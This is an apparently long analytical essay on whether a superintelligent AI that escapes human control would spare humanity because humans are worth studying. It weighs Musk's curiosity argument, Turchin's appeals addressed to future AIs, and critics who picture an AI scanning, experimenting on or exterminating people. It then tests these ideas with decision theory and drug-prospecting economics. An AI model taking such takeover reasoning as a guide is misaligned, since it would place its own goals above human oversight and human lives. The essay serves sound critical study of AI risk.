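# Does scientific value give powerful agents reason to preserve what they study?

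## The argument that a curious AI would spare humanity

Some people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to outgrow human control think humanity will survive because a powerful AI would find humans worth studying. Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI in 2023, has made this idea a large part of the company's case for its own safety. The idea rests on a more general claim that a powerful agent has a reason to preserve a weaker one it can learn from. Humans have often held power over other species and other peoples, so we can check this claim against history.

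A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. An *optimizer* is an agent that picks whichever available option best serves its goal. Writers on AI risk usually assume that a superintelligence would be an optimizer, and this assumption affects what they expect it to preserve. A farmer may leave a hedge standing because it does little harm, but an optimizer would remove it if another use of the ground would serve its goal even slightly better.

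An agent pursues a *terminal goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps achieve another goal. Someone saving for a house, for example, wants the money instrumentally. Likewise, an agent with *terminal curiosity* seeks knowledge for its own sake, while an agent with *instrumental curiosity* seeks it to help achieve another goal. Even a machine that cares only about making paperclips, the stock example in this literature, would want to know about steel.

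The argument also weighs two quantities. The *information value* of a thing is how much an agent expects to gain from what it could still learn by studying it. The *resource value* of the thing is how much the agent expects to gain by using its matter, energy, land or labour for something else. In these terms the argument runs:

1. Humans will build a superintelligence and will not be able to control it.
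2. The superintelligence will want knowledge, for its own sake or as a means.
3. Humans have information value for it.
4. Nothing else would yield the same information as well or as cheaply.
5. The information value of humans is greater than their resource value.
6. So the superintelligence will keep humans in existence.

Information value by itself gives an agent a *preservation motive*, a reason of any strength to keep something in existence. Critics mostly allow that an AI might have one, though some doubt that it would be curious at all. The critics' main objection is that an agent with this motive may not act on it. The agent may have a stronger reason to use the thing up, or it may turn to a *substitute*, meaning anything that yields the same information without the original, such as a genome sequence or a simulation.

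### Musk's version

In a July 2023 audio talk on Twitter about his new company, Musk said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", as Shin reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (2023). He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together were probably less interesting. In further remarks, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Musk said he preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI because whoever did that would have to decide whose morality to use. He called curiosity the best approach he could come up with.

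That version compares humanity only with rock, which is a weak comparison. Musk gave a better one in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned him about it at length. Musk expects AI to exceed the sum of all human intelligence within five or six years, after which the human share will shrink toward nothing, and he concedes that it would be foolish to suppose people could stay in charge of it. But he thinks they can still influence its values, and he would give it xAI's stated mission, to understand the universe. He argues that an agent with that goal has to continue to exist, spread intelligence, and be curious about everything, including where humanity will go next, and that humanity's survival follows as a corollary.

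Patel first raised the example of chimpanzees, saying that humans are trying to understand the universe but are not expanding the chimpanzees' range. Musk replied that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees and have chosen not to exterminate them, though they could. Patel asked whether that was the best case for humans, and Musk said he thought an AI with the right values would go further and want human civilization to grow. He did not say why people had made the zones. Sympathy or tourism might explain them as well as science does, and neither motive would carry over to an AI interested only in learning.

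Patel then asked whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms. They may be more interesting than rocks, but an AI could turn the same atoms into something that might be more interesting than people. Musk answered that an AI seeking understanding needs scope as well as scale, meaning many types of mind and not just a great quantity of one type. He argued that eliminating humanity would give the AI very few extra robots or solar cells, all identical to ones it already had, while it would lose the information that goes with humanity and any chance to see how humanity might develop.

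This is a much stronger argument than the one about rocks. It depends on *marginal value*, which is what one more unit adds, given what the agent already has. An AI with billions of robots would gain almost nothing from another thousand of the same make, but there is only one humanity, and destroying it would leave none to study. The argument only requires that humans be worth more to the AI than the last and least useful thing it would otherwise make out of them and their planet, even if they are not the most interesting thing in the universe.

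The weak point in Musk's argument is that it compares humanity only with identical robots. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why an AI that prized variety would not simply make its robots different from each other. He is plainly right to object to the comparison, because an agent that maximizes something would weigh humanity against every alternative. Part of Musk's point survives if new varieties of robot also become less instructive as they accumulate, so that after a million designs the next one teaches the AI less than humans would. That might be true, but Musk did not argue for it, and nobody knows how fast the decline would be.

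The small amount of resources needed to spare humanity also does little to support the argument. A small sacrifice is acceptable to the farmer with the hedge, but an optimizer still needs a larger benefit in return. It would give up "very few robots" to spare people only if it valued those robots less than what it could still learn from people. Mowshowitz also objects to the supposed corollary about humanity's future. If the aim is for some mind to understand the universe, the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity has no future.

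Musk described these outcomes as probabilities and said that an AI might not keep to its mission, but he maintained that trying was better than not trying. Patel suggested that this made Musk "in some sense" a doomer, since the best hope he offered was an AI that keeps people around because they are interesting. Musk replied that he was trying to be realistic.

### Studying humans in order to predict aliens

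Musk's plan requires somebody to design an AI to be curious. Another version of the argument requires only an AI that intends to pursue its goals for a long time. Turchin (2021) includes this version in *Message to Any Future AI*, among some forty arguments addressed to future AI systems. He hopes that an AI will read the text early in its development and decide not to kill everyone.

In this version of the argument, an AI that spreads into space may meet AIs built by alien species, and such a meeting could be the most dangerous event in its existence. It will want to know beforehand how common such AIs are and what they tend to want, but its only example of a biological species producing an AI is its own origin. Turchin argues that by simulating the human past, the AI could estimate how likely its own development was, make progress on the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why nobody has seen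 signs of aliens despite the vast number of stars), and model the alien AIs it should expect to meet. Those simulations become harder to get right if it has destroyed humanity early on. The AI's final goal hardly matters, since even one that cared only about accumulating gold would want to know who might take it. Defenders of this version claim that a wide range of superintelligences would follow this reasoning, though not all of them.

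One reply is that study has diminishing returns. The more effort an AI has already put into modelling aliens, the fewer insights it gets from further effort, and fewer still that it can act on. This report uses *satiation* to mean the fall in information value as a thing becomes understood. A single human generation might provide all the data an AI could use, and that is a very short time for a machine that expects to last for millions of years. Defenders answer that aliens are so serious a threat, and humans such rich evidence about them, that the study could run for billions of years.

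Even if humans were an inexhaustible subject of study, that would not guarantee their survival. Studying them would also have to be a better use of the next unit of resources than anything else the AI could think of. Other AIs exist anyway, require no extra resources to keep, and can be far more diverse than people. If machines usually replace the species that build them, machines are also a better guide than humans to what exists elsewhere in the universe. An AI could design new life forms and experiment on them, whereas human history happened once and can only be studied through its records. Earth's other animals also provide evidence about how intelligence evolves. If the AI did want humans to study, it could raise a few without preserving the rest.

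The best answer to all of these is that none of them is the AI's own origin. Human history led to the AI and cannot be replaced once lost. This argument has some force, but it supports careful record-keeping, perhaps with some living people kept in reserve for questions that the records cannot answer. It would also stop applying once an AI had met real aliens, because the AI would then have better evidence about them than anything it could infer from humans.

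The alien argument has a worse problem, which is how the AI would treat the people it simulates. An AI that simulates the past to learn how species give rise to AIs would want that past unaltered, including the famines and early deaths, and it could stop each run as soon as it had its result. Diminishing returns also suggest that an interstellar civilization would spend only a tiny share of its resources on such runs. A tiny share of a galaxy's resources could still support a great many people in comfort, but the AI's motive gives it no reason to make them comfortable or to keep any of them alive for long.

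### Appeals to an AI's uncertainty

Turchin also argues that killing humanity is irreversible. An AI that spares people keeps open every plan that would need them, and can still kill them later if it finds a reason to. Economists call this advantage *option value*, the extra worth of delaying an irreversible choice when the agent may learn more first. The argument does not depend on aliens or on any particular use for humans. Turchin adds that each person carries a great deal of unique information, which takes few resources to store and is nearly impossible to reconstruct, and that an AI might someday find a use for it that it could not foresee early on.

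*Epistle to the Successor* (2025), which revises an earlier open letter to a future superintelligence, makes the same appeal, asking advanced AIs to be "nice" to all Earth-based life, not just humans. The option-value argument is strongest for an AI that is about to turn whole planets into computing hardware. Such an AI should expect to learn vastly more than it knows now, so it has unusually good reason to wait. Bringing back an extinct species might also take more resources than leaving it alone would have.

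Option value gives even an agent with no affection for people a reason to preserve them, but only while it is uncertain whether they will be useful. A superintelligence would presumably make working out its best strategy a high priority, and if it concluded that humans had no part in that strategy, it would no longer have this reason to wait. The wait might be short by human standards, given how fast such a mind would think.

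These appeals also include fallback requests. If an AI has to kill humanity, Turchin asks it to do so reversibly, by freezing human brains or at least scanning them and storing the contents almost forever, so that it could reconstruct people later. This makes sense as a bargaining position, but it also offers the AI most of the option value of preserving humanity for far fewer resources than keeping people alive. An optimizer that found the original argument convincing would find this alternative even more convincing. Turchin puts the chance that the message would turn an unsafe AI into a safer one at around 1 per cent.

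### What scientists do with the things they study

Alexander sympathizes with Musk's plan. He values curiosity, dislikes the idea of permanently building one company's morality into a machine, and thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI. But he argues that curiosity cannot be the whole plan, because many scientists are curious about fruit flies and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies."

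His longer argument lists things a purely curious AI might do with people, none of which is leaving them in peace. It might find suffering more interesting than happiness. It might compare the two by letting half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group. It might learn most by keeping people in tanks and poking at them. It may also disagree with people about what is interesting about them. If the formation of fingerprints turned out to be the most complex and unpredictable thing about the human body, and food culture the dullest thing about people, the AI might grow fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

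Even an AI that wanted to watch people flourish would eventually have seen enough. Alexander gives the example of laboratory rats. Researchers have occasionally set up colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to experiments such as measuring how long a rat will swim before it drowns. The colonies were good for the rats while the researchers were still learning from them, but nobody had promised to maintain them afterwards.

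Leaving a society of billions intact is also a slow, resource-intensive way to find out how humans work. Alexander supposes that an AI might dissect a few thousand people, a form of *destructive sampling* (study that damages or uses up some or all of its subject), extract the general principles, and do the rest by simulation. The simulations need not be detailed. The computer game *SimCity*, for example, represents residents as bundles of preferences about things like traffic, which is enough for the game's purposes. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals because they were inconvenient, run its simulations until it lost interest, and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

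Alexander's list of unpleasant possibilities answers Musk's argument, even though much of the list is comic exaggeration and none of the possibilities is shown to be likely. Musk's conclusion requires that an AI would choose to learn from humans by letting them carry on with their lives. Alexander shows that there are many other ways to learn from them, and that several look more informative or seem to require fewer resources.

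### Why humans would rarely be the best means

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, treat Musk's plan as one instance of a common mistake. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a supplement to their book on the subject, they say people name something an AI might value, notice that humans provide some of it, and conclude that the AI would keep humans. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made this argument about simplicity, and others have made it about art.

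Critics of this argument use the example of an AI that values symmetry, which doesn't evoke the warm feelings that curiosity does. Humans have two matching sides and manufacture many wheels, but the AI could get more symmetry by rearranging their atoms into something more symmetrical than a person, or by replacing their economy with factories that produce symmetrical objects faster. Even if its idea of symmetry were so peculiar that only humans satisfied it, the people now alive would not be the most symmetrical people possible, so the AI would clone the best specimen or engineer improved ones. It would also have more efficient ways to store them than letting them move about freely.

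People have found no more efficient way to make eggs than having chickens lay them, so chickens are about as close to irreplaceable as the argument could require. Yet egg producers put them in factory farms, because cramped and unpleasant conditions were the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers also replaced the chickens they started with, breeding faster layers and, for meat, birds with breasts so large that some cannot walk. Farmed animals may also become unnecessary. Companies are now trying to make beef without cattle, and if they succeed there will be far fewer cows. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that where chickens' conditions have improved, the pressure came from people who care about chickens directly, which is a different preference from wanting cheap eggs. For an AI to keep people alive and well, they conclude, "it has to care about us at least a little."

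The egg example is a good one, but it only partly fits information about humanity, a limit the paper does not discuss. Eggs are interchangeable, so a farmer who can get the same egg from a better hen loses nothing by replacing the old one. Similarly, if an AI wants to know how intelligent social animals behave in general, an engineered species may serve it better than people do. But an AI that wants to know about *this* species, with the history it actually had, would have no more use for an improved human than a historian would have for an improved copy of a medieval manuscript.

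In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think it very unlikely that an AI would care about preserving its own history, and less likely still that it would keep people alive for that purpose. If it did care, it could instead keep brains "in amber", or a digital file of how everyone's atoms used to be arranged. In the most plausible story they know of in which humans go on living, the AI keeps records of the people it has killed, sends probes across space, and eventually meets aliens with their own superintelligence. Some of the aliens buy a copy of the records and run the humans in them as digital inhabitants of a zoo.

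The point about records weakens the argument more than the point about eggs does, because a historian with a perfect facsimile of a manuscript still has most of what the original offers. But no scan that an AI could make today would contain what humanity would go on to do, and Musk said he expected an AI to want to see that. To find out, the AI would have to leave people alone and watch, or simulate them well enough that it didn't need to watch. How much of Musk's case remains depends on how good a substitute a simulation could be, which is a technical question.

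### Three claims inside the word "preserve"

The two sides disagree about whether an AI would "preserve" humanity, but the word can refer to at least three different claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest version of the claim is that the AI would keep something of humanity. It could keep the whole *living system*, a *sample* of it, or a *record*, which is only data about it. For a forest, these would be the standing forest, a drawer of seeds and a table of measurements. Frozen brains, or a file that no one ever opens, would be enough to satisfy this weak claim. The arguments from curiosity support it fairly well, because an AI that seeks information has a reason to keep that information, and records take few resources to store.

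A stronger claim is that the AI would keep people alive. This follows only if some of what the AI wants to know can't be learned from records and samples, but requires living people going about their lives. Musk's point about humanity's future is one such argument, and another is that an AI might later have questions its records cannot answer. Neither argument establishes how many people the AI would keep. Turchin observes that keeping a small group on a single space base would take far fewer of an AI's resources than leaving the Earth intact. A small group might be enough for many research questions.

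The strongest claim is that the people the AI preserves would live well, which most people who find the idea comforting seem to have in mind. This requires either that free and happy humans are, and remain, the most informative kind to study, or that the AI cares about them for some reason besides what it can learn. Musk assumes something like the first condition when he says that it would be more interesting to see humanity "grow and prosper" than to eliminate it. He may be right about those two options, but the AI could also keep humans as a control group or in a tank. Being necessary to someone's purposes does not guarantee a good life either. Farmers, for example, have kept chickens for well over a thousand years, and some of the birds they now breed cannot walk.

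## How to weigh information against resources

The case for humanity's survival depends on whether an agent would gain more by studying people than by using them up. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has a standard measure of what an agent gains by learning something. Economists have used it since the 1970s to work out when to leave a forest standing. The same measure also shows how an agent can put a high value on what it could learn from something and still destroy it.

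### What information is worth

Suppose an agent must choose between several acts without knowing what state the world is in. If it chooses now, the best it can do is take the act with the highest *expected payoff*, which is the average of the act's payoffs in each state, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each state is. If it makes an observation first, it can take a different act for each result. The *expected value of information* is the expected payoff of the best choice after learning, minus that of the best choice now. With acts *a*, states *s*, possible results *e* and payoffs *U(a, s)*, it is:

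Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

This quantity is never negative if learning uses no resources. The act that looks best now will still be available afterwards. An agent that ignored the result and took that act would get, on average, what it gets by choosing now, so an agent that takes the best act for each result must do at least as well. The statistician I. J. Good gave this proof in a 1967 note. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

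Information value is zero if every possible result would lead to the same act. A doctor who will prescribe the same drug whatever a blood test shows gains nothing from the test, however much it would reveal about the patient. Likewise, even if thousands of facts about a species are undiscovered, the species has no information value for an agent if none of those facts would change what the agent does.

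That conclusion applies to instrumental curiosity. An agent with terminal curiosity values knowledge even when no choice depends on it, and engineers can build this into machines by rewarding them for learning new things. The reward adds to the value of information, but the agent still has to compare that value with what it would get by doing something else.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the proof also assumes that making the observation does not alter the thing under study. His example of a violation is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check. Destructive sampling violates the same assumption. The agent must also expect to learn correctly from the result and then act on it. The proof also fails under *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent judges an act partly by what the act would be evidence of. Such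 an agent may turn down free information if it expects the information to lead it to an act that is evidence of something bad.

Learning usually takes resources, so decision analysts also speak of the *buying price* of information, the most an agent should give up for an answer. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that no investigation of a question can be worth more than the buying price of its answer.

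### Waiting before an irreversible choice

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) study irreversible choices whose future costs and benefits are uncertain. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average, and treat that average as certain, make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that this practice may seem irrational but says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, had followed it.

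Suppose an agent owns a forest that it can convert to farmland this year or next, and either way the conversion pays 60. If it waits, it will find out whether the standing forest has a use worth 200. The chance of that is 0.2, and otherwise the standing forest is worth nothing to it. An agent that relied on averages would compare 60 with 0.2 × 200 = 40 and convert at once. But an agent that waits can keep the forest if the use turns up and convert it if not, so waiting is worth:

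0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 60 = 88

The agent waits. The answer is worth 88 − 60 = 28 to the agent, so the agent should give up at most 28 for it.

In four cases out of five it then converts the forest. Waiting is also better than promising to keep the forest forever, which is worth only 40. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, points out that waiting beats such a promise whenever conversion would be the better choice after a disappointing result. Option value is therefore a reason to keep the forest for now, but also a reason not to guarantee its future.

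The forest's information value of 28 is well below its resource value of 60, yet the agent leaves it alone for the year because waiting only delays getting the 60. An AI could therefore spare humanity for a while even if people's information value were below their resource value, but their information value would not be enough reason to keep them for good.

An agent loses something by waiting if it values next year's gains less than this year's. If it counts them at 0.6 of their face value, waiting is worth 0.6 × 88 = 52.8, which is less than the 60 it gets by converting now, so it converts at once. The information is still worth 0.6 × 28 = 16.8, but delaying the gain of 60 reduces its value by 0.4 × 60 = 24.

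Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes two measures that apply here. *Quasi-option value*, from the work of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the value of learning, assuming the agent waits. In this case it is 16.8. The measure that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for business investments is the net gain from being able to wait. In this case it is zero, because the agent does better by not waiting. The agent would therefore clear the forest even if a conservationist correctly showed that its quasi-option value was positive.

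The value of information also depends on what the resources are worth. If conversion were worth 150 instead of 60, the answer would be worth only 0.2 × (200 − 150) = 10, and if conversion were worth 200 or more, the answer would be worth nothing, because the agent would convert regardless of what it learned. Maxwell (2014), in *How much is new information worth?*, reports a similar pattern for koala conservation, where information was worth up to forty times more when the possible measures were about equally cost-efficient. An AI with a very valuable use for the Earth would have less to gain from waiting to learn about people, even if they were just as interesting.

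### When a substitute is good enough

In the forest example the agent can learn only by leaving the forest standing. Usually there are other ways to learn. Suppose an agent can keep a whole living system, a sample of it or only a record, and that the cost of each covers both its upkeep and the resource value the agent gives up:

| What the agent keeps | Information | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
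| Living system | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Sample | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| Record | 70 | 0.1 | 69.9 |

The living system yields the most information, worth two and a half times the resources needed to keep the system. An optimizer would still keep only the sample and use the remaining resources for something else, because moving from the sample to the living system would add only 10 to the value of the information but 35 to the resources used. Even the record has a higher net value than the living system.

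So it is not enough for information to be worth more than it costs. An optimizer keeps the living system only if the extra information from it, beyond the best substitute, is worth more than the extra cost:

information (living system) − information (best substitute) > cost (living system) − cost (best substitute)

The best substitute is the one with the highest net value, which may not be the one most like the original. With these figures, the living system would pass the test only if keeping it took resources worth less than 15, or if its information were worth more than 125. An agent may also combine substitutes. A sample and a record together might yield information worth 95 and use resources worth 5.1, in which case the living system would add only 5.

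Substitutes also weaken option value. Suppose the possible use worth 200 is a chemical that the agent could get equally well from seeds that cost 1 to store. The agent could then convert the forest now, keep the seeds and expect 60 + 0.2 × 200 − 1 = 99, which is more than the 88 it expects from waiting.

The 100 is the hardest figure to estimate because it covers everything the living system might one day teach the agent. That includes answers to questions nobody has thought of yet, for which a sample taken with today's questions in mind may be useless. There is some sign that formal calculations miss part of this value. According to the University of Queensland's *Resolving the value of information paradox for ecological management*, the world spends $133 billion a year on environmental management, half of it on data collection and research. Mathematical models regularly suggest that this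 half is too much, but ecologists disagree. The models may leave out questions that nobody has framed, and if so they would undervalue living systems too, but the models may also be right.

Nobody has figures like those in the table for a real species or a real people. But one can often apply the test without them by finding out what scientists could learn only from the original and what its owner gave up by keeping it.

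### What moves the result

Irreversibility favours preservation. Substitutes, satiation and impatience count against it, and so, in most cases, do rivals.

Irreversibility has this effect only when the agent is uncertain and can learn more. If it can't, according to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing, however permanent the loss. Irreversibility also comes in degrees. A cleared forest may grow back with different plants and animals, and an agent would have less reason to hesitate before wiping out a species if someone could recreate it from a sample. Delay itself can do permanent harm. Governments that put off action on climate change avoid spending money they could never recover, but they also allow more warming.

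The basic result holds for all-or-nothing choices like the one about the forest, but it is less clear whether it holds when the agent can convert any fraction of the land. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of his conclusions needed changing in that case, and economists have since debated how widely the effect holds. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than most had recognized, though it fails for people who strongly prefer steady consumption from one period to the next. The effect may also be modest in practice. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

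In *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, Moscarini and Smith (2002) calculate how quickly further observations lose value when an agent repeats the same kind of observation to settle one question. The first few may be worth nothing, because they are too few to change the agent's choice. Eventually, though, each new observation is worth roughly a constant fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 0.9, the value of another observation falls to a tenth after about 22 more. An agent that stops once the next observation is worth less than the resources it uses would therefore make only about 22 more if each observation used a tenth of the resources. More informative observations make the fraction smaller, so an agent with better instruments has reason to stop after fewer observations.

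This theorem covers a single question with a fixed set of possible answers. A living population keeps changing, so studying it can keep leading to new questions, much more than studying a file of measurements can. This is probably the best reason to think the population's information value could last, and Musk's point about humanity's future depends on this reason.

The slower the research, the less impatient an agent has to be to cut down the forest. An agent that discounts future gains at 5 per cent a year would leave the forest standing for an answer due in seven years, when waiting would be worth 62.5 today, but not for one due in eight years, when waiting would be worth 59.6. Traeger gives an example with a similar threshold, in which a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing with equal probability. Waiting to learn the payoff is worthwhile only if the decision maker values next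 period's gains at more than two-thirds of their face value. A machine that expected to last for millions of years might hardly discount the future. But it would still act as if it were impatient if taking resources now would help it acquire more, because it would lose some of that growth with each year's delay.

Waiting also depends on nobody else taking the thing first. If there is at least a 32 per cent chance that a neighbour will clear the forest first and leave the agent with nothing, waiting is worth less than 60, and even a perfectly patient agent converts now. Grenadier (2002) finds that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting to invest. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000) describes an extreme case in which two identical firms want an asset that goes entirely to whichever moves first. Each firm wants to move just before the other,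 so they invest as soon as there is any profit in it, and the value of delay disappears.

Rivalry can also delay investment. In Weeds's main model, firms invest in research without knowing when it will succeed, so a firm that starts first can still lose, and its move pushes the other firm to start sooner. In some equilibria both firms wait longer than a single firm would, because neither wants to set off a patent race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners, who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one tries to break away. Two powers that wanted the same forest might leave it standing for a similar reason. The forest would then survive because they feared each other, not because they hoped to learn from it, and once one of them moved the other would have good reason to hurry.

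## Wild species as a source of new drugs

In the early 1990s, many conservationists hoped that *bioprospecting*, the search for useful chemicals in wild organisms, would pay for the protection of rainforests. Their hope led economists to try to put a price on what people could still learn from a tropical forest. Plants, animals and microbes have evolved chemicals that deter predators and fight infection, and some of these also work as medicines. *Biodiversity Prospecting*, a 1997 article from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, reported that nearly a quarter of prescription medicines in the United States contained ingredients derived from plants. Doctors treat leukaemia, for example, with drugs from the rosy periwinkle of Madagascar. If the forests held more such drugs, the companies looking for them would have a reason to preserve the forests.

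### Merck's agreement with Costa Rica

In the mid-1980s several technical advances, including much smaller-scale biological tests, revived interest in screening plants for drugs, as Miller explains in *The Realized Benefits from Bioprospecting*. In 1991 the American drug company Merck signed an agreement with INBio, Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute. Merck got exclusive access to INBio's collections of natural products in return for a million-dollar payment, help with research and a promise of royalties on anything it sold, according to the economist David Simpson in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services*. INBio's director speculated that Costa Rica would soon earn more from bioprospecting than the $300 million a year it earned from coffee.

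It never earned more than a tiny fraction of that. *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation* (Costello and Ward, 2007) puts Merck's total investment at less than $5 million and reports no major discovery that benefited both the company and the forests. Costa Rica's first commercial products from bioprospecting came in 2005 from another INBio partner, the biotechnology company Diversa, which developed an enzyme for manufacturing cotton and a fluorescent protein that chemists use as a marker. Merck gave away its Costa Rican collections in 2011, and by 2013 INBio was reportedly asking the public for donations to pay its staff.

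Merck had bought samples, which it could test even if the forest they came from was gone. Simpson points out in *The Price of Biodiversity*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that most of Merck's money covered INBio's costs of processing the material, not access to wild species. If a sample had been promising, collectors might have gone back to the forest for more, but Merck found nothing of value.

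The companies behind these ventures had other reasons to give up, so their failure does not prove that the forests had little information value. Campaigners accused the companies of "biopiracy", meaning the theft of poor countries' biological wealth. In the Mexican state of Chiapas, indigenous groups protested that they had not agreed to let samples be collected, and a project sponsored by the US government closed two years early. Chemists were also getting better at making drug candidates without natural sources. Economists needed a model of the search to work out how much the forests themselves were worth to a drug company.

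### What one more species is worth

Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, built the model that later work has argued about. Suppose a company wants one particular drug and can test *n* species for it. Each species has the same chance *p* of yielding the drug, whatever the results for the others. A test costs *c*, and a success pays *R*, after which the company stops looking. One more species matters only if all the others fail, which has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The company would then pay *c* for a chance *p* of gaining *R*, so the extra species is worth:

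(pR − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

Simpson and his colleagues set the number of species, *n*, at 250,000, about the number of known plant species. They put the chance that a test succeeds, *p*, at 0.000012 (roughly 1 in 83,000), the payoff from a success, *R*, at $450 million, and the cost of a test, *c*, at $3,600. On these figures, a test brings in $5,400 on average, a gain of $1,800 after its cost. The company would need to test one more species only if the other 250,000 had all failed, and the chance of that is about 5 per cent. The extra species therefore adds about $90 (5 per cent of $1,800) to the value of the search.

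The whole collection is worth far more than this suggests. With the same figures, the chance to search all 250,000 species is worth about $143 million for each drug sought, or $570 per species. A company would pay a great deal to keep all of them from disappearing, but only $90 to save one if the rest survive. Simpson and Sedjo (1996), in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*, compare this to the old puzzle of why water, which everyone needs, is so much cheaper than diamonds. People clear forests a piece at a time, so the marginal value, rather than the total, affects whether they clear the next piece.

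Companies look for many drugs, and a species is worth $90 for each search. Simpson and his colleagues assumed that natural sources would keep yielding about ten new drugs a year, which requires about 10.5 searches because some fail. That makes a species worth about $940 a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, an endless income of that size is worth about $9,400 today.

The value of a species can be used to estimate the value of a hectare of its habitat. Clearing a hectare rarely wipes out every species there, because most of them also live nearby. In the formula ecologists commonly use, the number of species rises with the area of habitat raised to a power of about 0.25, so a forest that loses half its area loses only about 16 per cent of its species. Losing one more hectare therefore reduces the number of species by a quarter of the average number per hectare. Of the 18 threatened regions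 in the study, western Ecuador had the most plant species found nowhere else relative to its area, with 8.75 per 1,000 hectares. A hectare there was worth 0.25 × 0.00875 × $9,400, or about $21. In some of the other regions, a hectare was worth only pennies.

### Why a better chance of success does not help

According to Costello and Ward, Simpson and his colleagues chose a very low chance, 1 in 83,000, because that value makes an extra species worth as much as possible. If the chance were 1 in 125,000, a test would only just cover its cost and an extra species would be worth nothing. If the chance were twice as high as 1 in 83,000, each test would be worth more, but another species would be so likely to yield the drug first that the extra one would be worth only about $18. At 1 in 25,000, it would be worth 65 cents.

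*Redundancy* limits a species' information value when researchers could learn the same thing from another species. Coffee and tea both contain caffeine, so anyone looking for caffeine could do without one of them. If useful chemicals are common, there will be plenty of other sources, and if they are rare, the next species probably doesn't contain one. Simpson recalls that after one of his talks a man told him about a promising new antibiotic just isolated from soil. Simpson asked whether he knew the phrase "cheap as dirt", implying that a the source of a valuable drug can be so abundant that it is worth little itself.

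The next plant is worth little because the company could learn the same thing from many others. This redundancy is different from satiation, since the model allows for ten new drugs a year forever and the company never runs out of things to learn from plants.

Delay reduces the value further. Simpson and Sedjo extend the model to include testing time. A laboratory that tested 10,000 species a year would need 25 years to reach the last of 250,000, and at a 10 per cent discount rate a payoff then would be worth about 9 per cent of its face value today. Faster testing would bring the payoff forward, but Simpson and Sedjo doubt it would do much for conservation, because if the next species were worth much, companies would already have paid for the equipment to test it sooner.

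### Knowing where to look

The economists Gordon Rausser and Arthur Small objected in *Valuing Research Leads* (1999) that nobody searches a huge collection by testing it in random order, and that biologists have good clues about where to look. Plants can't run away from predators, so they tend to make more elaborate chemical defences than animals do. Frogs have no shell, and many use toxins to deter predators. After screening the venom of only seventy snake species, researchers found an anticoagulant that reached human trials. Companies also mounted expensive expeditions to remote places, which would make little sense if every species were equally promising.

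A promising species is valuable in their model because it may save the company a long search. Suppose ordinary species each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a drug, their supply is unlimited, and each test costs $1,000. Finding the drug by testing ordinary species takes 10,000 tests on average and costs $10 million. If a healer's advice points to a plant with a 1 in 100 chance, testing it first costs $1,000 and saves an expected $100,000, so the plant is worth $99,000 even with an unlimited supply of ordinary species.

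Once the drug is valuable enough to justify the search, a further increase in its value does not make the plant more valuable, because the company would have found the drug eventually anyway. If the cost of a test falls to $100, the value of the plant falls to $9,900, so better search technology makes a good lead less valuable. An AI that could test chemicals for almost nothing would have less use for the species that human experts now think most promising.

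Rausser and Small then calculated the value of land in the same 18 regions, treating each block of 1,000 hectares as a lead and ranking the blocks by how many unique plant species they held. In their calculation, the best land, in western Ecuador, was worth about $9,000 a hectare. They did not offer this as a firm estimate or claim that counting unique plants is a good way to find drugs. But a company would probably pay to conserve a forest worth that much, and the result revived hopes for bioprospecting.

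Costello and Ward found that knowing where to look had almost nothing to do with it. They repeated the calculation with the blocks in random order, and a hectare in western Ecuador was still worth $8,836, compared with $9,177 in the best order. Even in the worst possible order it was worth $8,455. Most of the difference from the original $21 came from other assumptions:

| Assumption | Simpson and colleagues | Rausser and Small | Effect on value |
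|---|---|---|---|
| Species available to test | 250,000 | 39,605 | × 12.5 |
| Effect of area on species | A quarter of proportional | Proportional | × 4 |
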